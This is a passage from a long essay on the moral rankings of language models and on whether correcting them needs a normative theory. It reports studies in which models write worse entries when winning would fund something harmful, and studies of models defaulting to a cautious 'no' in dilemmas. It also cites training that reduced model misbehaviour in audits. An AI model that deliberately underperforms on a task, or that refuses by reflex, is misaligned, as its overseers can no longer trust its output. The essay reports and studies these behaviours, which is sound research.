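GPT-4o's rate was about ten. A rate of 1.12 is so close to equality that a small change in wording could reverse it.

The rankings still favoured some countries over others. Most of the highest-ranked outcomes involved saving 60 people in poorer countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Bangladesh. Five of the seven models ranked saving one person in Saudi Arabia among the three lowest outcomes. Everyone in these outcomes is saved from a terminal illness, so it is hard to see why the same rescue should be worth less in Saudi Arabia or Norway, even if people in poorer countries have greater needs.

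### Whether models act on their rankings

An implausible ranking matters more if it affects what a model does, and Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that it might. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects the quality of its work. They had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for imaginary competitions, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models then compared an entry of each kind without seeing the prize. If models tried harder for outcomes they preferred, the entries for top-third outcomes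 should have won more often.

They won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, because entries written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. The models also wrote worse when winning would fund something clearly harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries without a sponsor. So the purpose of the work could affect its quality, but the model's ranking of lives or policies did not.

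This is good evidence that the utilities don't work like a person's motives. The rankings could still do harm, because a model that writes equally good essays for any cause might recommend one cause over another. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations. Charities or hospitals that asked a model to allocate money would be relying on the kind of choice the rankings measure.

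### A preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they had a stronger omission bias. A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and found another bias. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded in a way that left the physical action the same. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I continue the treatment?" and "Should I stop the treatment?"

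As with the Moral Choice Machine, the form of the answer can affect the verdict, although newer models read the question far better.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test built from 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" both times means doing nothing both times, but the deer lives on in pain in the first version and dies quickly in the second. Answering "yes" to one question and "no" to the other gives the same outcome in both versions.

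| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The larger model in each family was more consistent, which suggests that the problem lessens as models get larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely chose to do nothing in both versions, but it chose to intervene in both more often than any other model did.

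"No" always means doing nothing in this test, so the test can't distinguish omission bias from the habit of saying no, which Cheung and colleagues had identified as a separate bias. Answering no to both questions may also be reasonable, since someone who thinks the two outcomes are about equally good might leave the decision to the friend each time. Lee and colleagues chose the dilemmas because a language model gave opposite answers when it played adherents of different ethical theories, so many of the choices are probably close. The models answered no to both questions about 30% of the time on these dilemmas, compared with 12% on the ones the researchers had discarded.

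Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of making the models more consistent. Asking a model to state a relevant moral principle before answering reduced the double noes, as did asking it to reason step by step. Asking it to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the other version of the dilemma, increased them. The researchers suggest that a model which starts with a cautious "no" then produces justifications for it. Stating a principle first did not fully fix the inconsistency, because some of the double noes became double yeses.

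### What tests of moral competence measure

A model can agree with people about which acts are wrong and still reason badly about them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the model's judgements with a supposedly correct answer, usually from crowdworkers or experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, regardless of whether it matched such an answer. Three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information, and just one made the model pick out the morally relevant details from a stream of raw information.

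Checking whether a model's verdicts match those of human annotators is a particularly poor test for counterintuitive rankings. If most annotators approve of buying factory-farmed meat, a model that condemns it loses marks even if its argument is sound, while a model that approves because it has learned a common prejudice gets full marks. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes.

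Models' verdicts also don't show how difficult a choice is. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested four models in April 2025 with choices such as whether a company should spend its limited budget on worker safety or on reducing pollution. People find choices between two important values harder than routine ones, such as whether to take a better-paid job or one with a shorter commute. On average, the models rated both kinds as about equally difficult. They were also more decisive than people when two important values conflicted. In an easier case, where worker safety conflicted only with profit, they chose safety every time. Their confidence in the hard cases is therefore a poor guide to how clear the answer is.

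Kilov and colleagues tested reasoning more directly. They gave 12 dilemmas from published research to six models and to ordinary people. Each had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without an answer key. The models did at least as well as people on all five tasks. GPT-4o's largest advantage was in identifying relevant features, where it scored 0.33 on a scale that sets people at 0. Under the formula that links severity scores to comparisons of two acts, that score gives GPT-4o's answer a 58% chance of being preferred to a person's.

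For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. The models were no longer better than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse, and the other three did about as well. Claude's score was −0.35, which means its answer would beat a person's only 41% of the time. The models still explained their reasons and drew conclusions as well as people did.

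The new scenarios differed from the published ones in more than their irrelevant details. The models may have seen the published dilemmas during training, which alone could explain some of their earlier lead. Using the same new dilemmas with and without the irrelevant details would separate the two explanations. Professional philosophers in the second experiment scored no better than the other people, which could mean either that expertise adds little to such cases or that untrained judges can't recognise it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

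The result still matters for rankings, because a phrase such as "eat meat" or "kill people" already identifies the morally relevant act. A request for a week of cheap dinners doesn't mention animals, so a model that ranks factory farming sensibly when asked about it could still fail to identify it as an issue when writing the shopping list.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

Developers who want to correct a bad verdict can train a model on cases like the one it got wrong or teach it why some actions are better than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared these approaches on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training on cases similar to a test of fictional dilemmas improved the model's score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even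 though the test required it to act rather than give advice. It also helped to train the model on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why.

The experiments measured misbehaviour, not how a model ranks different wrongs. If the same pattern holds for rankings, training a model to say that killing a person is worse than eating a meal might correct that pair and leave many others wrong. Training it on the reasons killing is worse would be more likely to correct pairs not included in the training.

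## Whether correction needs a normative theory

A developer who teaches a model why killing a person is worse than eating a meal has to decide which reasons are good ones. A normative theory, meaning a set of general principles about which acts are right or wrong and why, would provide them. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that learning from human behaviour and opinion cannot replace such principles. Applied to the meat ranking, their reasoning goes like this:

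1. Anyone who calls the ranking wrong is applying a standard.
2. The corpus cannot supply that standard, because the corpus produced the ranking.
3. More human judgements cannot supply it, because someone would have to check those judgements too.
4. That leaves only principles with an independent justification.

If all four premises are true, nobody can correct the ranking without a normative theory. Unchecked opinion isn't enough to justify a correction, but that alone doesn't show that a theory is necessary.

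### From "is" to "ought"

Kim and colleagues start from the is-ought gap, the idea that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. They use a version by the philosopher Daniel Singer (not Peter Singer, who wrote about animals): "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." An earlier paper by the same three researchers, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, has a simple example:

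- Few people tell the truth.
- Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical.

The premise could be true and the conclusion false. Adding "whatever most people do is ethical" would make the argument valid, but that premise is normative, and hardly anyone would accept it.

The Moral Choice Machine's output has the same gap. "Kill people" scores 0.002 higher than "eat meat". This difference is a fact about a sentence encoder, and it implies something about killing only if a higher score means a less serious wrong.

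The gap between what people believe and what is right is a problem for the model's critics too. "Almost everyone thinks killing a person is worse than eating meat" is a fact about opinion, so it doesn't show on its own that the ranking is wrong. A critic has to add a normative premise, and the simplest is "killing a person is worse than eating a meal of meat". This premise provides the standard that correction requires, but it isn't a theory, because people can be sure of it without knowing any general principle that implies it. Critics don't need a premise about killing or meat to fault a ranking that changes when someone rewords the question.

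In 2018, Kim and colleagues argued against closing the gap once and for all with the premise that machines ought to have our values. They said that most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would do harm, and that people don't want to share all the values they observe in others. In 2021 they added that the premise needs a justification. The point about cheating is persuasive against systems that copy behaviour, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users. It is less persuasive against systems like Delphi, which learn from people's judgements, because someone who cheats may still judge cheating to be wrong.

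### What the corpus can supply

Kim and colleagues write that using a learning system to generate the principles would be "viciously circular", because those principles are needed to evaluate the system's training data. Suppose an engineer asked the Moral Choice Machine "Is it okay to rank eating meat as worse than killing people?" and got a positive score. The score would offer little reassurance that the ranking was right, because it would come from the same model that produced the ranking.

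The second premise, though, isn't quite true as stated. The ranking depended on the readout as well as the corpus. When the Darmstadt group changed the readout, the same encoder put killing people far below eating meat. A large corpus also contains many standards. The religious texts that the group used include commandments, and the web is full of moral arguments, including Peter Singer's.

But the corpus can't show which of these standards to use. Most people would prefer the second readout's ranking because it puts killing people near the bottom, where they already thought it belonged, and that preference didn't come from the encoder. The premise is therefore true only in the narrower sense that someone has to choose between the standards a corpus can suggest.

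### Whether more judgements can supply it

Kim and colleagues doubt both of the obvious choices, the public and experts. They cite research on "bounded ethicality", which means acting against one's own moral commitments without noticing. For example, people favour members of their own group, or fail to see wrongdoing when they have a financial interest in not seeing it. Professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as everyone else's.

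Voting doesn't solve the problem. The Moral Machine website collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars, and researchers proposed using them in a Borda count, which gives each option points according to how highly people rank it. Kim and colleagues say the reasoning is valid but has a doubtful premise, that the option with the most points is right. They point out that Pennsylvania legislators voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

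Moral labels also lack a ground truth, an independent fact that can show whether a label is correct. Doctors can use biopsies to check the labels that train a program to find cancer in scans. If two annotators disagree about whether an act is wrong, the only further evidence is more judgement and argument. Developers still have to decide which labels to trust, and they do so whenever they choose annotators, discard answers or, as with the ETHICS dataset, leave out divisive subjects. A model trained on human judgements therefore rarely just describes opinion, even if its developers never mention a theory.

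All this supports the claim that someone has to check human judgements, but it doesn't follow that the checker needs a theory. People check their eyesight with more eyesight when they hold a ruler against the lines in an optical illusion. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people play the same role in ethics as sense perceptions do in science. The comparison is imperfect, because a scientist whose observations are wrong will eventually make a false prediction, and nothing similar happens to a person with a prejudice.

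But people with very different moral theories can use some of the same checks on moral judgement, such as whether people keep a judgement when they are better informed. In a 1972 case on the death penalty, the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that the American public knew too little about it and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Researchers can test such claims by informing people and asking them again. They could also ask people about factory farming before and after a visit to a farm. The method fails if people share a prejudice that no amount of information removes. So the third premise is right about raw judgements but too pessimistic about judgements that people have made with care.

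### How principles and data divide the work

Kim and colleagues' hybrid method uses principles to determine what would have to be true for an act to be ethical, and data to determine whether it is true.

The method begins with an action plan, which combines an act with the agent's reasons for it. Their main example is a person, a, who steals a watch from a shop:

- C₁(a): a would like to have an item on display in a shop.
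- C₂(a): a can get away with stealing it.
- A(a): a will steal it.

The plan is (C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A(a), which means that a regards reasons C₁ and C₂ together as justifying act A.

The generalization principle comes from Kant. An agent who thinks that certain reasons justify an act must accept that they justify it for anyone who has the same reasons. With C for all the reasons together, a plan passes only if

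◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

From left to right, this means that a can rationally believe (◇ₐ) that it is physically possible (P) for everyone (∀x) to adopt the plan while a's own reasons still hold and a still acts on them. With a particular plan filled in, the formula becomes what Kim and colleagues call a test proposition. For the watch, this proposition is false because if everyone stole when they could get away with it, shops would install better security, and a could no longer get away with it. How shops would react is a question of fact, and the researchers suggest asking shop owners.

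One of the two remaining principles, the utilitarian one, requires that a plan produce at least as much total expected utility as any alternative that passes the other tests. People's opinions can affect whether a plan meets this requirement, because they affect how people act, not because the majority decides what is right. For example, pulling out without waiting for a gap in the traffic causes accidents where drivers expect others to wait, but elsewhere drivers expect it and make room.

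The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent is rationally bound to regard as inconsistent with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Murder and enslavement are extreme violations because they interfere with so many of the victim's plans. Pulling a pedestrian out of the way of a car they haven't noticed is not a violation. The pedestrian planned to cross only if no car was coming, so the rescuer's reason (a car is coming) and the pedestrian's reasons can't all hold at once. If the street were empty, pulling the pedestrian back would interfere with their plan to cross.

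In this method, "bottom-up learning does none of the normative work". A model trained on text could be used to estimate how shop owners or drivers would react, but not to decide which principles to apply.

### The missing reasons in "kill people" and "eat meat"

The Moral Choice Machine's phrases can't go through these tests, because they name an act and give no reasons for it. Someone has to supply the reasons, and the verdict depends on which ones. The plans in this table are invented, and the results follow from the principles as Kim and colleagues state them:

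| Plan | Generalization | Autonomy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a relative to inherit early, because I can get away with it | Probably fails, since the police would watch heirs more closely | Fails | No need to check |
| Kill an attacker, because nothing else will save my life | Passes | Passes, because the attacker's plan is unethical | Depends on the alternatives |
| Buy chicken for dinner, because I enjoy it and the shop sells it | Passes, since most people already do this | Depends on whether chickens have plans | Depends on whether chickens count |

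"Kill people" covers both of the first two plans, so no single verdict fits it. To score the phrase, the machine has to average over the two plans or ignore the difference between them.

The verdict on the chicken dinner depends on whether the chicken's welfare counts, which the principles leave open. Kim and colleagues derive these principles from what it means to act for reasons. A chicken can suffer but presumably can't justify its behaviour, so it is probably not an agent in their sense. Their utilitarian principle counts everyone whom an act affects, yet they support it by arguing that happiness must be valuable "for any agent". A defender of Peter Singer's view would reply that a being counts if it can suffer. Both sides could use the same formula but include different animals in the total.

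The tests also return only pass or fail. If animals don't count, the dinner may pass while murder fails, so murder ranks as worse. If animals do count and the dinner also fails, the method can't rank the two. One could compare how much utility each act loses relative to the best alternative, but an autonomy violation isn't a quantity of utility, so this would miss part of what makes murder wrong under the theory. The proposal therefore gives a standard for judging whether an act is wrong, but the meat ranking is mostly about how wrong each act is.

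### The insight needed to apply a principle

In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) objects that a machine would already need moral insight to apply such principles. To run the generalization test, it would have to know what agents regard as a justification, judge what is rational to believe, and imagine a world in which everyone acts the same way. McDonald thought the AI of the time could not meet these demands.

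That part of the objection is out of date, because language models can now list plausible reasons for an act and describe what would happen if everyone did it. In the tests by Kilov and colleagues, they explained moral reasons as well as ordinary people did.

Another part hasn't aged. McDonald argues that the three principles allow things that are plainly wrong, and gives two examples with self-driving cars:

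- In "Lock", buyers agree that the car will keep them locked in unless they are about to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people.
- In "Veer", everyone agrees that when a crash seems inevitable, a car may swerve into a smaller group of pedestrians to save a larger group of passengers.

Both policies seem to pass because everyone consents to them, everyone could adopt them, and they maximize utility. McDonald thinks both are wrong because they treat people merely as means, which Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids. The autonomy principle can also be too strict. If two guests want the last slice of brie, their plans conflict, but the one who gets there first does nothing wrong.

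McDonald would therefore give the Formula of Humanity a larger role. But factual data cannot show what a person is in the moral sense, or when someone is using a person merely as a means. Philosophers disagree about both, and Singer extends personhood to some animals. This disagreement matters for the meat ranking because, if pigs are persons, farming them is a clear case of treating persons merely as means.

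A language model could apply the word "person" to new cases, but it would have learned how from text and human feedback. Learned judgement would then help settle moral questions, which Kim and colleagues wanted to exclude. They could answer that judges also need judgement to apply a law, and that the law still limits their decisions. That answer is reasonable, but by giving it they would abandon the idea that principles can correct learned judgements without depending on any.

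### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

McDonald rejects the three principles because of what they imply about particular cases. John Rawls developed this kind of reasoning into the method of reflective equilibrium. One starts from considered judgements and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, one revises whichever seems less secure, until the principles and judgements fit together.

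Suppose someone begins with the principle that an act is worse the more suffering it causes. This principle fits the judgement that torture is terrible but conflicts with the judgement that killing a person painlessly in their sleep is very wrong. Few people would give up the second judgement, so the principle has to change, perhaps by also counting the life the victim loses. The new principle implies that factory farming is seriously wrong, because it causes great suffering and shortens lives. Someone who thought eating meat was harmless must revise that judgement or find a good reason to exclude animals.

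Reflective equilibrium allows correction from the first step without a theory already in place, so it is a direct alternative to the fourth premise. One worry is that the method only makes people's prejudices consistent. Norman Daniels responded with "wide" reflective equilibrium, which adds background theories to the principles and judgements, for instance about what persons are or what morality does for a society. Evidence that a judgement comes from bias can then count against that judgement. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, since two careful people could still reach different equilibria about eating meat.

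Machine ethics has a version of this route from cases to principles. The project website Machine Ethics lists the steps: find cases where people generally agree on the better act, identify the relevant features and duties, derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and build the principle into a system that can defend its choices. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program along these lines that learned a decision principle from four cases. The approach is promising where experts agree, but it is less useful for questions about meat because the disputed cases are the ones that need correcting.

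Kim and colleagues object that an intuition "is not itself a valid argument". That is true, but an intuition serves as a premise, and every argument needs premises. Their own justification begins with the observation that agents act for reasons. Because of the is-ought gap, this observation can't establish an obligation unless they add a norm, such as the requirement to apply one's reasons consistently. Most people accept that norm, but it is controversial whether a murderer breaks it, since the murderer may not claim to be justified. In their 2021 paper, they leave the defence of the principles to other works. Readers of those works would have to judge whether the premises are plausible, much as Rawls asks people to judge cases.

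### Judging cases without principles

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Rawls and denies that morality needs principles. According to Cecchini, the extreme form of this view, called particularism, holds that no moral reason is independent of context and that principles are useless or even harmful in practice. Pleasure, for example, usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse. If Dancy is right, no theory could correct the meat ranking, and people would have to judge each comparison on its own.

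The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith asked how anyone could then learn the difference between right and wrong. Children hear a limited number of examples and go on to judge new acts. If wrong acts have a pattern in common, that pattern amounts to a principle, even if it is too complicated to put into words. If they have none, it is a mystery how the examples help. Dancy suggested that neural networks, which learn from examples without being given rules, might show how such learning is possible.

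Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, used a neural network model to explore whether moral cases can be classified and reclassified without moral principles. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that the training set had only 22 cases. A case in which Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives was labeled "permissible", while one in which he kills her and makes a lot of money was labeled "not permissible". Most cases also appeared with the roles reversed. Guarini concluded that a network might be able to classify nontrivial cases without moral principles, but that reclassification, or changing one's mind about a case, was "more problematic".

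A later network, described in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013), shows why. The paper uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compares this with a pregnancy that results from rape. Some people at first think it is permissible to let the violinist die but not to have the abortion, which they regard as killing. They then notice how similar the cases are and change their minds about abortion.

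Guarini trained the network to make the same initial judgements. It represented each of 326 cases as a list of 24 numbers, much like an embedding, before giving a verdict. In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it was trained to, but its internal representation was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones.

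"Closer" here refers to the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely a group is spread. With a single number per case, it is

distance = |case − group average| / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a case lies at 0, the impermissible cases average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the permissible cases average −6 with a standard deviation of 3. The case is closer to the impermissible average in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 4/1 = 4 from the impermissible cases and 6/3 = 2 from the permissible ones, so it fits better among the permissible cases.

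The network thus contained evidence that one of its verdicts fitted badly with the others, but it couldn't use it because it had no way to represent reasons or compare its own verdicts. Guarini suggests that a separate process of explicit reasoning could take the similarities as input. Even then, the similarity wouldn't determine which verdict to change. A person who sees that the two cases are alike could decide either that abortion is permissible or that disconnecting the violinist is wrong. Norcross's argument about the puppies leaves the same choice.

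The results also offer Dancy less support than he hoped. In the 2013 network, killing seemed to count against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour, and the verdict depended on which outweighed the other. Guarini calls such considerations contributory standards. Unlike "never kill", they allow exceptions, but they are still general. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises a related doubt about whether Dancy's view can explain why some cases are more similar than others. Nobody wrote the contributory standards into the network, so it could follow a pattern without having a theory, much as a child can speak grammatically without knowing any grammar.

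Guarini's networks are tiny, and all their cases involve killing someone or letting someone die. Unlike them, current language models can change a verdict when a user points out an inconsistency, though not necessarily for good reasons. Graff (2024) argues in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that learning properly from moral examples depends on sharing a human "form of life", and that artificial agents are more feasible in restricted areas of public morality. If Graff is right, giving up principles would make correction harder for developers, who would have no rule to write down and no assurance that the model had learned the right thing from the examples.

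### Fair agreement instead of true principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) accepts much of the argument for principles. Learning from large amounts of human data can't solve the problem by itself, because people could be mistaken and someone has to choose the data. But Gabriel rejects the search for the true moral theory. Even if a philosopher found it, other reasonable people would remain unconvinced, and building it into powerful technology would impose one group's values on everyone else. Gabriel instead proposes looking for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements.

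Gabriel discusses three ways to do so, which would treat the meat ranking differently.

People may already agree on some principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the leading candidate for such a consensus. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because rights promote welfare. Nearly all versions protect people from violence, so a model based on them would treat killing people as a grave wrong, but human rights don't cover chickens. Broader principles don't help much either. A survey of 84 documents on AI ethics found agreement on five principles, including avoiding harm, but the documents differed over what the principles mean and to whom they apply.

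The second approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. They would surely want protection from being killed. Whether they would protect animals depends on how the thought experiment is set up. If they know they are human, they have little selfish reason to protect animals. If they might turn out to be broiler chickens, which far outnumber people, they would probably abolish factory farms first.

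The third approach is to combine individual views through a fair voting procedure. Killing a person would almost certainly be ranked as worse than eating meat, and in most countries eating meat would also be rated acceptable.

All three therefore correct the ranking of one meal against one killing without requiring a complete moral theory, but they do need some normative premises. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and anyone who calls a procedure fair is making a moral claim. These premises concern how people should settle disagreements, so they are easier to share than premises about meat. But animals take no part in any of the agreements, so someone who thinks farming is a great injustice could accept that the procedure was fair to every person and still think its result was wrong.

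### Counterintuitive rankings from theories

Replacing a corpus with a theory doesn't guarantee believable rankings. Gabriel notes that each of the main Western moral theories either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided.

The classic example is Kant's view that you may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether your friend is in the house. *Intuition, Morality and Principles* retells the story with a Nazi at the door and presents it as a counterexample to Kant's theory, since most people think you may lie to save a friend. Taken as a ranking, Kant's view makes lying to the murderer worse than telling him where your friend is. Many people would find that about as hard to accept as the Moral Choice Machine's result on meat.

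A theorist can accept the result, as Kant did when he argued that a person who tells the truth isn't to blame for what the murderer does with it. A theorist can also argue that the theory, properly understood, doesn't imply the result. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out that a murderer usually hides his purpose and assumes you don't know it. A lie would therefore still deceive him even if everyone lied to murderers, so the lie passes Kant's test.

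Kim and colleagues explain in a footnote that an honest machine could still lie to a madman with a gun who asks where your spouse is, because this is one of the "well-known exceptions from moral philosophy". Their own generalization principle doesn't obviously allow it. The madman isn't hiding his purpose, so if everyone lied to armed men who asked such questions, armed men would stop believing the answers and the lie would no longer work, just as theft would no longer work if everyone stole. The autonomy principle allows interference with a would-be killer, but an act has to pass every test. The researchers appear to make the exception because they trust their judgement about the case more than the test. This is sensible, and it is how reflective equilibrium works.

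Even when a theory's rankings look absurd, it still has the advantage that critics can examine and reject the reasons for them, as they have done with Kant's for more than two centuries. The Moral Choice Machine outputs only a number. But a theorist who asks people to accept a surprising conclusion can't dismiss the meat ranking just because it is surprising.

### One ranking, all rankings and the justification

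Much of the disagreement about whether correction needs a theory comes from using one word for three different tasks.

Correcting a single ranking doesn't require a normative theory. An engineer who is sure that killing a person is worse than eating a meal of meat can add that comparison to the training data or adjust the score by hand. The engineer needs to be right about the comparison, but doesn't have to know which general principle makes it right.

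Correcting all of a model's rankings is much harder. A list of n acts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the hundred verbs in the first test of the Moral Choice Machine make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand acts would make 499,500. Nobody can check them all, and users will ask about acts that aren't on any list. The correction therefore has to extend to new cases. It could do so through a written principle or through a pattern that the model has learned from well-chosen comparisons or reasons, as Guarini's networks learned that killing counts against an act. Developers could then check a random sample of pairs to estimate how often the model disagrees with the people who check it. Where those people disagree with each other, as they do about meat, the sample wouldn't show who is right.

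Justifying a correction means giving reasons to someone who doubts it. Kim and colleagues focus mainly on justification, and their argument is strongest here, because "most annotators said so" is a poor answer to someone who thinks that most annotators are prejudiced. But a justification may not require choosing between theories. Someone who gives animal suffering the same weight as human suffering will still rank killing one person as far worse than eating one meal of meat, and someone who objects to murder because it violates a right will rank them the same way. When rival theories support the same ranking, a developer can defend it without deciding which theory is true.

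A lifetime of eating factory-farmed meat is different, because whether it is worse than one killing depends on how much animal suffering counts. The theories differ on that, and careful people disagree about it too. A developer whose model has to rank the two could argue for a particular weight, which requires a view about the moral importance of animals, or for a fair procedure to choose the weight, which requires a view about who should have a say.
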